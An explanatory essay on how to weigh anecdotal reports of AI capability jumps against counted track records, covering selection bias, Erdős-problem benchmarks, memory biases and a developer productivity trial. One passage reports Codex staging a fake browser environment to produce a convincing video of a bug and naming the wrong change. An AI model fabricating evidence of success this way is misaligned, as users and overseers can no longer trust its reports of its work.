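# Anecdotal reports of AI capability jumps, and track records that test them

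## What a report of a capability jump claims

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google bring out new versions of their AI models several times a year. A *release* is a version that people can use from a known date. After most releases, some users write that a task that used to fail now works. An *anecdotal report* like this describes one person's or team's experience with a model, without a fixed procedure or a count of attempts. Readers often take it as evidence of a *capability jump*, an improvement between releases larger than the earlier trend would predict. Testers can look for a jump more formally with a *task suite*, a set of tasks with fixed wording and grading rules that they run unchanged on successive models. They then calculate each model's *success rate*, which is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of all attempts.

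On 28 October 2026 the programmer and blogger Simon Willison declared that AI-built computer games had reached an inflection point, in *The October inflection point for vibe game development* (Willison, 2026). "Vibe" development means that the model writes all the code and the human never looks at it. Willison had made four games this way in a few weeks and had enjoyed playing all of them. One, a spot-the-difference puzzle about trees, came from a single prompt. He mostly credited Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released on 22 September. Models had for some time produced things that looked like games, but he had not thought they could design a fun one. Several people he met at a conference that weekend were having similar experiences. His impression was that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell a little short at making games fun, though he had not done "an exhaustive study".

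Three weeks earlier, he had been more careful about a related ability, composing music. Willison (2026) had asked Opus 5.5 to write music for a computer game, got back six tracks and a player for them, and found the results surprisingly good. He wondered whether text models had learned to compose in the past few months, and wrote that finding out "would need some careful experiments with other recent and not-so-recent models". By 28 October he was listing music generation among the things Opus 5.5 had meaningfully improved at, with a link to the same six tracks as support. The tracks are good evidence that Opus 5.5 can write game music, but no evidence of what Opus 5 or Fable 5 would have done with the same request.

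### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who writes "it just works now" may be making any or all of these claims:

1. The model can do the task, in the sense that it has done it at least once.
2. The model does the task reliably.
3. Earlier models could not do it.
4. AI progress has sped up.

One success is enough to show that a model can do something, as long as somebody checks it. Checking matters more now that models are good at producing work that looks successful. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find the change that had introduced a bug. Codex named a change and, when Luu asked for proof, supplied a video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu found the video convincing but tried to reproduce the bug by hand anyway. He discovered that Codex had built an artificial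 browser environment to stage the failure, and that it had named the wrong change. A user who trusted the video could have reported a success that never happened. Willison's games are easy to check, since anyone can play them in a browser. They show that Opus 5.5 can make a game that at least one experienced developer finds fun, but they don't establish the other three claims.

Measuring a model's reliability requires counting its failures as well as its successes. For *30 Creators Tested What Claude Opus 5.5 Can Do* (Karo, MacLellan and colleagues, 2026), Karo asked newsletter writers to give Opus 5.5 the same vague prompt for a video, changing only the name and web address of their publication, and to score how satisfied they were. Twenty-one people sent in scores, which ranged from 0 to 10 with a median of 6. Six people gave 8 or more and six gave 3 or less, so an honest post by one of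 them could have announced either that Opus 5.5 makes videos now or that it doesn't. If a score of 8 or more counts as success, the success rate was 6 out of 21, or 29%.

Even that figure combines results from different setups. Some of the writers already had saved skills and brand material that the model could use, and Karo concluded that they "weren't running the same experiment as everyone else". Such material is part of the *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A success rate always measures a model together with a harness, so a user who reports on "the model" is usually reporting on both.

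Someone has to run earlier models on the task more than once or twice, with the same prompt, to show that they could not do it. Suppose an older model succeeds at a task 30% of the time. A user who tries it twice will see two failures with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If the next release is no better, the user's first attempt with it will succeed with probability 0.3. So about 15% of users who try the old model twice and then the new one once (0.49 × 0.3) will see two failures followed by a success, even though the new model is no better. Ten straight failures would be stronger evidence that the old model could not do the task, because a model with a 30% success rate fails ten times in a row only about 3% of the time.

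Willison's own record is better than most here, but it has a gap. In August he gave Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra the same prompt, for a game about thieving raccoons, with one attempt each, and judged the OpenAI version much better (Willison, 2026). The game that changed his mind in October came from a less even comparison, described in *Battle Drones* (Willison, 2026). Fable 5 built a first version in July, and it was no fun. In October he told Opus 5.5 to "massively improve" the graphics and gameplay, and the result looked much better but still bored him quickly. He then decided to give the models a proper chance to prove him wrong, and told Opus 5.5 to make the game a lot more fun, which worked. But the same model had failed one round earlier, so the new instruction clearly explains some of the improvement, and his wording suggests that Fable 5 never had that chance.

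Other people date the arrival of playable AI-built games differently. *Shepherd's Dog* (van Gilst, 2026) describes a sheepdog game that van Gilst had wanted for years and used as a personal test of new models. Fable 5 built it in one go in June 2026, in 45 minutes and for more than €20 of usage, and van Gilst called this the first time any model had managed it. That same month, Lex Toumbourou used Fable 5 and an older Claude model to build a fighting game for a nephew's birthday, but the result wasn't worth playing for more than a couple of minutes. Toumbourou reported success in November, with Fable 5.2, in *Fable 5.2 One-Shotted My Nephew's Dream Game* (2026). The games company Spawn, whose account Willison also passed on, credited Fable 5 with making its nearly autonomous development possible and found Opus 5.5, which Willison had praised in October, not quite up to the job. These accounts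 can all be right, because they involved different games, different harnesses and different ideas of good enough. But "earlier models could not" is true only of a particular task, and shortening the claim to "AI can make games now" removes the detail a reader would need to check it.

Measurement can test these claims separately. Willison (2026) quotes a test by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous abilities in models. The team picked 100 tasks at random from an internal benchmark in which a model must exploit a flaw in a program to take full control of what the program executes. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, succeeded in 4% of trials and Claude Mythos Preview in 6%. Two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, never did. So the ability exists, but it is very unreliable, and it is new on this benchmark. The earlier models may still have the ability at a low rate, because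 at one attempt per task, a model with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 100 tasks about 37% of the time.

The claim that progress has sped up needs the most evidence. Showing that a later gain came faster than an earlier one takes at least three dated measurements on the same scale, and in practice many more, because each measurement is noisy. The best-known scale is the *time horizon*, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites figures from METR, a research organisation, showing that the time horizon on software tasks has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. That is evidence of a *trend break*, a lasting change in the rate of improvement. A single jump doesn't establish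 a trend break, because progress may then continue at its old pace.

People cannot tell which of these has happened by using a model, no matter how much they use it. Willison seems to know this. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) looked back at the coding agents of November 2025 and called the new models incremental improvements that had crossed "an invisible line" between often making mistakes and being reliable enough for daily use. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) had spent three extremely productive weeks with Fable 5.2 and, in November 2026, could not decide whether that release was a new inflection point or "just another incremental improvement".

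### How far one report should move a reader

A report can be honest and accurate and still carry little information. What matters is how much more likely the report is in a world where the jump happened than in a world where it didn't. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio:

P(report | jump) / P(report | no jump)

The ratio is the probability of seeing such a report if there was a jump, divided by the probability of seeing it if there was not. You update a belief that there was a jump by converting it to odds and multiplying by this ratio.

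Suppose, using made-up but reasonable numbers, that before reading any reports a reader gives a 20% chance that a new release is a real jump at some kind of work. If it is, the reader has a 90% chance of seeing someone say so. If it isn't, the chance is still 60%, because many people try every release and some will happen to get good results. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. The prior odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, so the new odds are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375. As a probability, that is 0.375 / 1.375, or about 27%, so an enthusiastic post raises the reader's estimate by about seven percentage points.

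With the same numbers, hearing nothing would be more informative than the post. The chance of hearing nothing is 10% if there was a jump and 40% if there wasn't. This likelihood ratio of 0.25 would lower the probability of a jump from 20% to about 6%.

Several reports can, in principle, raise a probability more than one does. If five reports were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, their combined ratio would be about 7.6, enough to raise a probability of 20% to roughly 65%. But people who write about new models read one another, borrow one another's prompts and go to the same conferences, so their reports aren't fully independent, and the fifth adds much less evidence than the first.

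A report of a capability jump is stronger evidence if it would be hard to produce when nothing has changed. Choosing the task beforehand helps, because someone who chooses it after seeing the output can nearly always find something impressive. Van Gilst had the sheepdog game in mind years before Fable 5 existed. Recorded failures also help, and van Gilst keeps earlier models' attempts in a public repository. Willison had a similar and perhaps better record. His August posts described the raccoon games, the better of which he found dull after about 90 seconds, and in a September talk he reassured an audience that making games fun was still a job for humans. Someone who has publicly said that models can't do something is less likely to claim without good reason that they now can.

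Neither of them gave a count of attempts, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts to cut loading times across every page of a web application. Opus 5 made smaller improvements that also changed how the application behaved. The count is strong evidence that Opus 5.5 does that job reliably, but weaker evidence of a general jump, because Anthropic chose which of its tests to include in a launch announcement and gave no matching count for Opus 5.

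Suppose a report with a task fixed in advance, recorded failures and a count would appear 30% of the time after a real jump and 3% of the time otherwise. Such a report is rarer than the enthusiastic post in both cases, but it is 10 times as likely after a real jump, so a reader who started with a 20% probability that the jump was real should end at about 71%.

### What anecdotes are good for

Anecdotes are still useful because they have advantages over formal tests, including speed. Van Gilst published within days of Fable 5's release. Willison (2026) has a stock prompt, close to a one-task test suite, that asks for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. He ran it on Google's Gemini 4 Neon the day Google introduced the model.

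Anecdotes can also cover work that no benchmark tests. In November 2026 the historian Mark Humphries, whose account Willison quotes, gave GPT-6.2 Astra an anonymous sketchbook from 1808 held at Yale. In 22 minutes the model identified a likely creator, the vicomte de Chabot, from a diary entry that put him near one of the places in the book. It also predicted that Chabot's travel journal, available only by order from a university archive in Cleveland, would confirm the match, and it did. One success doesn't establish how reliable the model is, but this one is unusually well verified because the model made its prediction before anyone had looked at the journal.

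People who dismissed the enthusiasts have sometimes been wrong too. Williams points to a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with a proven record of good predictions, put the chance of an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025. This forecasting error doesn't vindicate any particular anecdote, but it should make readers slower to assume that the enthusiasts are the ones with bad judgement.

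Most valuably, a person who is playing around can stumble on an ability nobody had thought to test. Willison described his theory about the limits of AI game design over dinner, then asked Opus 5.5 to make the game more fun, and it spent 12 hours playtesting and rebalancing it. A suite of game-building tasks written that summer would probably have graded whether the game ran and how good it looked. For example, one early tester in Anthropic's announcement had several Claude models build a game from a single prompt, and the scores Anthropic reported were for graphics and polish.

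## Why successes are reported and failures are not

Someone who gets a surprising result from a new model has something to post about, while someone who gets nothing useful usually goes back to work without reporting it. The reports people read are therefore subject to *selection*, which means any process that makes the cases one sees differ from the cases that occurred.

A simple model shows how much selection matters:

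success stories = attempts × success rate × chance that someone reports a success

Suppose people try a model on hard tasks 1,000 times in an ordinary week. It succeeds 5% of the time, and people post about half the successes, so they write 25 posts. When the developer launches a new version, people make 5,000 attempts in a week. They will write about 125 posts even if the new version is no better than the old one. A reader who sees five times as many success stories can't tell whether the model improved, more people tried it, or users became more eager to post.

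The share of posts that describe successes is a bit more informative than the count. If users report 1% of failures, the 950 failures in the ordinary week lead to about 10 posts, so 72% of all posts describe successes. The launch multiplies the posts about successes and failures alike by five, which leaves that share unchanged, whereas doubling the success rate to 10% would raise it to 85%. This comparison only works if people's reporting habits stay the same, and a launch probably changes those too. The 72% is also rather alarming in itself, because the model in this example fails 19 times out of 20.

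The number of attempts to use AI can grow very quickly. *AI in math*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that authors acknowledged using AI in 4% of new mathematics preprints in April 2026 and in 25% in August. Better models probably explain some of the rise, and some authors may have become more willing to disclose using AI. But the number of attempts very likely grew a lot too.

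### A 1% success rate over 600 problems

A model that nearly always fails will still produce impressive results if people give it enough problems. If a model solves 1% of hard problems and is given 600 of them, it will solve 6 on average. The chance that it fails on all 600 is 0.99^600, or about 0.2%, so it has a 99.8% chance of solving at least one. Even a model with a 0.1% success rate would have a 45% chance of solving at least one.

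Luck also matters. A model that averages six successes will get three or fewer about 15% of the time, and nine or more about as often. Two companies with equally good models could announce three solutions and nine, and the lucky one would look three times as good.

This calculation assumes that all problems are equally hard, but real lists usually contain a few easy problems and many that the model can't solve. For the same average success rate, unequal difficulty makes at least one success even more likely. But once a model has solved the six easy problems, running it again on the other 594 may produce no more successes.

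### Regression to the mean

People often judge a model by its most striking output. Its next outputs will usually disappoint them because of *regression to the mean*. Luck usually contributes to an extreme result, so a more ordinary one tends to follow.

If 20 people each give ten tasks to a model with a true success rate of 30%, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them will see six or more successes. That person has reason to be enthusiastic and will probably write about it. If they then give the model ten more tasks of the same kind, they should expect three successes, and they may well conclude that the developer has quietly made the model worse.

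### Who gains from a success story

Developers want to show what their models can do, and they decide which results to announce. They also decide who gets early access and which testers' comments to publish, so testers who want early access again have little reason to emphasize failures.

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased version of its Astra model had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science on which researchers had made no real headway for at least a decade. The company put the cost at under $2,000 per problem. Willison noted that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged failed attempts at other major problems, but that the company did not disclose how many.

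The cost per solution and the success rate depend on how many problems OpenAI tried. If it tried only these ten, each solution cost up to $2,000 and the success rate was 100%. If it tried 100 and spent the same on each, each solution cost up to $20,000 and the success rate was 10%. A mathematician deciding whether to pay for an attempt on another problem would want to know the number tried. eWeek called for a set of open problems, chosen in advance, on which every failure would count.

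### "Solved" problems with old solutions

Mathematics is a good place to study selection because one public list contains hundreds of open problems. Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of mathematical questions, some famous and some almost forgotten. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website to catalogue them. By September 2026 it listed 1,217 problems, of which 652 remained unsolved.

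On this website, "open" only means, roughly, that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one, as Sawhney and Sellke explain in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten such problems. According to Scientific American, AI tools helped get about 100 problems reclassified as solved in the following months, mostly by finding old solutions. That is useful work, but a reader who sees "AI helps settle 100 open problems" will probably assume that most of the solutions were new.

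Other announcements did claim new mathematics, but several of the results turned out not to be new. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe how problem #333 briefly attracted attention on social media because GPT-5.2 Pro had "solved" it, although a solution was already in the literature. For problem #397, GPT-5.2 Pro and another AI system, Aristotle, found a correct counterexample. Someone then recognised the problem, which *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) identifies as coming from the 2012 test that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The success may therefore be partly due to *contamination*, the presence of a task or its solution in a model's training data.

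Problem #281 is harder to classify. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao calling the solution "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. Earlier proofs exist, so the problem wasn't really open, but Tao judged GPT-5.2 Pro's proof to be "rather different" from them.

The claim that AI solved Problem #728 has held up better. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes it as the first Erdős problem that mathematicians recognised as solved by AI on its own, with no earlier solution known. KoishiChan, a volunteer who had often found old solutions to problems that AI was said to have solved, searched for one and found none. However, Kevin Barreto, who was partly responsible for the result, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work.

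### Counting the failures

Tao (2026) wrote on 17 January that the reporting bias against negative results was one of the biggest statistical biases in judging how often AI tools succeed. People and companies whose tools make no progress on an open problem have little incentive to say so, and if they do, the post is less likely to go viral than one about a success.

Tao recommended a new database by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven that recorded failures as well as successes. He took it to show that the true success rate on Erdős problems was "only on the level of a percentage point or two". With more than 600 problems open, that still meant an impressive number of real contributions, but nearly all were to problems at the easy end of the list. He did not think these yet showed that the typical Erdős problem was within reach.

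The database, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, mostly contains attempts by GPT-5.2 Pro. Reviewers can label an attempt as incorrect, trivial, already known, or correct only on a technicality, among other things. The database is much better evidence than social media posts, but it isn't a controlled test. Contributors can choose which attempts to submit, some attempts have no review, and "solved" means only that the model claimed a solution. The one or two percent figure is therefore an expert's estimate from imperfect data.

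A percentage can also describe either the share of problems a model can solve or the share of its attempts that succeed, which is its success rate. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports the first kind, Tao's estimate that one to two percent of the open problems were simple enough for AI to solve with minimal human help. If a model solves the same ten problems every time and never any others, more attempts will produce more posts about successes but no additional solved problems.

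Feng and colleagues provide a more complete count. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind mathematics agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems that the website then listed as open. The agent's checker rejected most of the answers. Human mathematicians graded the rest and, where an answer looked promising, searched the literature for earlier solutions. On Tao's advice, the team published the numbers for each stage.

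| Outcome | Number | Share of the 700 problems |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's checker judged the answer possibly correct | 212 | 30% |
| Human graders found the answer technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| The answer addressed the problem Erdős intended | 13 | 1.9% |
| The answer was apparently new, at least in part | 5 | 0.7% |
| The answer was apparently new and settled the whole problem | 2 | 0.3% |

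Any of these figures could appear in a post as "the success rate". The count drops from 63 to 13 because in the other 50 cases the agent had correctly answered a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often due to an ambiguous definition or a mistake in the written problem. Eight of the remaining 13 already had solutions in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a rate of successful proofs, since it mixes new proofs with existing ones that the agent had found.

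Nobody graded the 488 answers that the checker rejected, so the agent may have solved more problems than the table shows. But Feng and colleagues say that they may have missed earlier solutions, and they thought none of the five new results would be enough for a research paper. Some were at the level of exercises for graduate students.

Being careful also lost them credit. At one point they had nine apparently new solutions, but a literature search cut the number to five. By the time they published, other people had independently obtained five of their 13 results. They were content to give up the credit, but anyone who wants it has a reason to announce results before checking them.

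### FrontierMath Erdős

In August 2026, Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complained that most of the evidence about AI's mathematical ability still didn't come from controlled conditions. On 1 September, Epoch AI released a benchmark that tries to fix this. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, take four faults of announced results from Tao's essay and add the last one on this list:

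1. Developers announce successes but not failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate.
2. They often don't disclose the number of attempts or the cost of computing.
3. Outsiders don't know how much human mathematicians guided the model.
4. Some or all of a solution may already be in the literature, and so in the training data.
5. Nobody runs different models on the same problems, so it is unclear when an ability first appeared or which models have it.

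Bloom had criticised using his website as a measure of AI progress, because its problems vary so much in difficulty and importance. For the benchmark, he went through the 652 unsolved problems and chose 68 conjectures from 65 of them that he considered especially interesting and difficult. He included a problem only if a human who solved it could expect to publish the result in a high-level journal. All 68 were open in August 2026, so no model with earlier training data could have memorised a solution.

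A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A separate program confirms that the model has proved the exact statement on the list and hasn't added assumptions. The model works without human help or internet access, though it can consult an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers. It gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

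Epoch AI ran five models on the 68 problems. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). Two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none, and neither did Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

OpenAI hadn't yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the software charged the model at GPT-5.6 Sol's lower prices, which gave it nearly twice the intended budget. With the extra money, the model also disproved problem #1, a conjecture from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". The real cost was $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom left the disproof out of the score, although an ordinary announcement would surely have led with it.

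A score of two against zero is weak evidence by itself. If two equally good models solved two of these problems between them, a single model would have both about half the time. But Epoch AI also ran GPT-6 Astra on the same problems again, with varying settings and sometimes larger budgets:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| #74 | 6 of 6 |
| #126 | 4 of 4 |
| #1 | 2 of 4 |
| #548 | 1 of 3 |
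| #571 | 1 of 3 |

The two successes in the official run were clearly not flukes. GPT-6 Astra solved #74 and #126 in all ten attempts, for under $300 each time, while the other four models each tried both problems once and failed. This is good evidence that the models really differ on those two problems. Regression to the mean is easier to see further down the table. GPT-6 Astra can prove #548, but someone who had heard only about that success would be wrong to count on another in the next attempt.

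On 56 of the other conjectures, GPT-6 Astra made 172 completed attempts and solved none. Luck mattered somewhat, but the choice of problem mattered far more, so anyone who tested the model only on #74 would think it almost never failed.

The benchmark also gives a realistic price for a solution. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate an expected cost of about $10,000 per solution, based on $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate. The extra attempts brought the total solved to five problems, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem.

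A model that can do this kind of mathematics can still score 0% if it finds a good argument but runs out of money while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example of how long that translation can be. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous Erdős problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof took 18 pages, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to build up a deep result that Lean's library lacked. The selection of problems also reflects Bloom's tastes. Seven of them concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, so one new idea could conceivably settle several.

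First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, offers another way to count every failure besides using harder problems. It uses research questions that its contributors have solved but never posted online. Its first batch of ten appeared in early 2026. According to The Sociable, the organisers found that public models confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two passed expert review.

OpenAI then ran an internal model on all ten problems and published its attempts, as *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that the company thought at least five attempts were likely to be correct, after experts found a mistake in another that it had been confident about. Researchers sometimes prompted the model to clarify or refine its reasoning, so this wasn't a test of the model alone. But because the company had to account for all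 ten problems, readers could see the failures.

### When the success stories were right

Results in the months after Tao's warning in January 2026 showed that AI mathematics was not mostly hype. Physics World reports that in the spring, Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of an Erdős problem that mathematicians had worked on for 60 years, and the model solved it. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture followed in May. Bloom, who is not enthusiastic about Erdős problems as a benchmark, counts it among three solutions that together marked a "watershed moment" for AI in research mathematics.

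In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and said Claude Fable 5 had found it. The conjecture is famous, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* points out that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which remains open.

The autumn results were stronger still. On 6 October, OpenAI released a large collection of new proofs from an internal model, more than 700 by Epoch AI's count. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of Bloom's 68 problems (25%) as solved, many of them in that release. This figure isn't comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 3%, because it counts solutions by anyone, at any cost and after any number of attempts. But Bloom had fixed the list in August, so OpenAI could not have chosen easy problems afterwards.

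OpenAI had also become more open about how it got its results. According to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published the October proofs with statistics on how many problems it had attempted. It estimated that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Willison had found this sort of information missing two months earlier.

First Proof found improvement too. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best model got six or seven of the ten problems right in the second batch. In the third batch, which First Proof (2026) ran in early October, GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36, and ProofCouncil, a harness that uses the same model, solved nine for $1,888. Each solved two more than in the previous batch. The batches contain different problems, and only ten each, so the two extra solutions could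 partly reflect an easier set. An easier set is a much weaker explanation for the whole change since the start of the year, when only two of the public models' proofs held up.

A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 failed on all ten problems in October, at a cost of about $2,000. Reviewers thought Kimi K3 generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was used for most of the attempts in Ivanisvili and Seven's database. So someone who tested only the best open-weight model in October could honestly have reported that AI was still useless for research mathematics.

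Tao's numbers were compatible with the enthusiasts' excitement. When a model improves, it solves the easy problems on a list first, so its early successes will be rare and unrepresentative even if many more will follow. The January results showed that models had reached the easy end of the Erdős list, and the low success rate showed that they hadn't got much further. Neither could show how quickly models would move on to the hard problems. A success rate also applies only to a particular model at a particular time, so in October the "one or two percent" figure still described a model from the previous December.

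But mathematics is a selected example too. It gets attention, here and elsewhere, partly because AI went on to make so much progress in it. To estimate how often a few striking successes lead to larger advances, we would need a list of every field where people were excited about AI in January 2026, including those where little happened afterwards.

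## Why users misjudge how much a tool has improved

Even someone who posted about every attempt, good or bad, could misjudge how much a new model has improved, because people rarely go back and run the previous one. They compare the output on their screen with their memory of sessions from weeks or months ago.

Faulty memory can distort a user's sense of how much a model has improved, as in this hypothetical example. Suppose a user gave the old model 50 tasks and it succeeded at 30, or 60%. Three months later, they remember 15 of the 20 failures, because each one took up an afternoon, but only 10 of the 30 successes. They therefore remember the old model succeeding at 10 of 25 tasks, or 40%. The new model succeeds at 7 of its first 10 tasks, all of which they remember, so an improvement of 10 percentage points feels like 30. If they had instead remembered 20 successes and 5 failures, the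 old model's success rate would seem to be 80%, and they would probably complain that the new model was worse.

### Which experiences come to mind

The *recency effect* is the tendency to give the latest experiences more weight than earlier ones. The term originally described memory for lists. *The recency effect* (Baddeley and Hitch, 1993) explains that when people recall a list of words straight away, they tend to remember the last few very well. Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)* describes the classic experiments. In 1962, Murdock showed 103 students lists of 10 to 40 words and found that they recalled the first few words and the last eight better than those in the middle. Four years later, Glanzer and Cunitz found that the advantage of the last words disappeared when soldiers counted aloud for 30 seconds before recalling a list of 15 words.

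The recency effect can disappear in half a minute, but Baddeley and Hitch point out that it can also operate over weeks, for example when people recall rugby games. It could therefore affect someone comparing models released months apart. In one study, visitors to a research unit had to say where they had parked a month earlier. Those who had come only once remembered as well as people who had parked there that day, while those who had come twice, a week apart, did considerably worse. Baddeley and Hitch borrow an analogy with telegraph poles along a railway line, where the nearest poles are easier to tell apart than the distant ones.

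Similar experiences seem to blur a memory more than time alone does. Someone who tried a model once in March may remember that attempt clearly in September, while a daily user will remember the last week and a general impression of the months before. Heavy users have seen far more of a model, but they may be worse at recalling what it was like on a particular day.

These experiments measured what people recall, not what they conclude. The *availability heuristic* links the two. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) use this name in *Availability* for estimating how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The method usually works because common things are generally easier to remember, but it fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

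In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, presumably because it is much easier to think of words by their first letter than by their third. In other versions of the experiment, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

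Another of their experiments more closely resembles trying out AI models. People listened to a list of 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 who then said which sex had more names, 80 wrongly chose the one with the famous names. Just as famous names are easier to recall than obscure ones, an AI agent that works for hours and delivers a finished program is easier to recall than a slightly wrong spreadsheet formula. Spectacular failures are memorable too, so availability can also make a model seem worse than it is.

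### Remembering the past as worse than it was

People also adjust their memories to fit the change they expected. *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984), by Michael Conway and Michael Ross, reports an experiment with students who wanted to study better. The students first rated their study skills. Some then took a study-skills course while the others stayed on a waiting list, and afterwards both groups tried to recall their original ratings. The students who had taken the course remembered rating themselves lower than they had, while the waiting-list group made no consistent error. The course had no effect on grades, but students who expected to improve could still believe they had by remembering a worse starting point.

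Ross and Anne Wilson later found something similar without any course. In *From chump to champ* (2001), people criticised their distant past selves more than their present ones, even when ratings from the time showed no improvement. *A comparison of conventional and retrospective measures of change in symptoms* reports that surgery patients judging from memory saw more improvement than conventional measurements showed, at least after hernia repairs and keyhole gall bladder removals.

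Applying these results to software is a guess, since they concern people's opinions of themselves and their own health. People don't need to think less of last year's chatbot to protect their self-esteem, but someone who has just read a launch announcement expects the new model to be better, much as Conway and Ross's students expected their course to work.

A lower opinion of the past can also correct an earlier overestimate. Before training, people often don't know enough to see how much they lack, and *Right-sizing interprofessional team training for serious-illness communication* cites evidence that they "routinely overrate their knowledge or skills". Training can then change the standard by which they judge themselves, which researchers call *response-shift bias*. To avoid this bias, *Communication skills training and the conceptual structure of empathy among medical students* waited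 until a course was over, then asked 295 Japanese students to rate themselves both as they were before it and as they were after it. The paper acknowledges that faulty memory, and the students' feeling that they must have learned something, could distort the answers.

The error can also make the past look better. *Quality Assessment and Modulating Factors on Self-Regulatory Behavior in Peer-Assisted Medical Learning* compares ratings from 335 course participants in 35 areas of competence. Their memory of their starting level differed significantly from their original rating in 23 areas, and in 22 of those they remembered it as better.

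A user who gave an AI-built game 8 out of 10 in 2025 might give the same game a 4 today, after playing better ones. If they now give a new game an 8, comparing that score with the 2025 score would hide a real improvement. A user who kept the old game can replay it alongside the new one and judge both by the same standard.

### A 20% speed-up that was a 19% slowdown

In early 2025, METR measured how inaccurate people's impressions of AI can be. Its trial compared working with AI to working without it. Like users comparing a new model with an old one, the participants had to judge how the work would have gone with a different tool.

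For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects contained over a million lines of code. The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. They typically recorded their screens while they worked, and noted how long they spent on each task. METR paid them $150 an hour.

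The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When the coin flip allowed AI, they could use any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows what everyone expected and what happened.

| Who estimated the effect of AI | Change in working time | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
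|---|---|---|
| Economics experts, in advance | 39% less | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts, in advance | 38% less | 62 minutes |
| The developers, in advance | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measurement | 19% more | 119 minutes |

The trial was small, and the confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The true slowdown may have been slight, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% speed-up the developers thought they had experienced.

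The developers had a decent idea of which tasks would be long. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they misjudged the difference AI made. To estimate that difference from experience, a developer who has just finished a task with AI has to imagine doing it without AI, since nobody does the same task twice.

In the screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it prompting, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They were also idle a little more often. They accepted less than 44% of the code the AI generated. Some said working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken easier work for faster work. However, Becker and colleagues found unclear evidence on whether developers were trading speed for ease.

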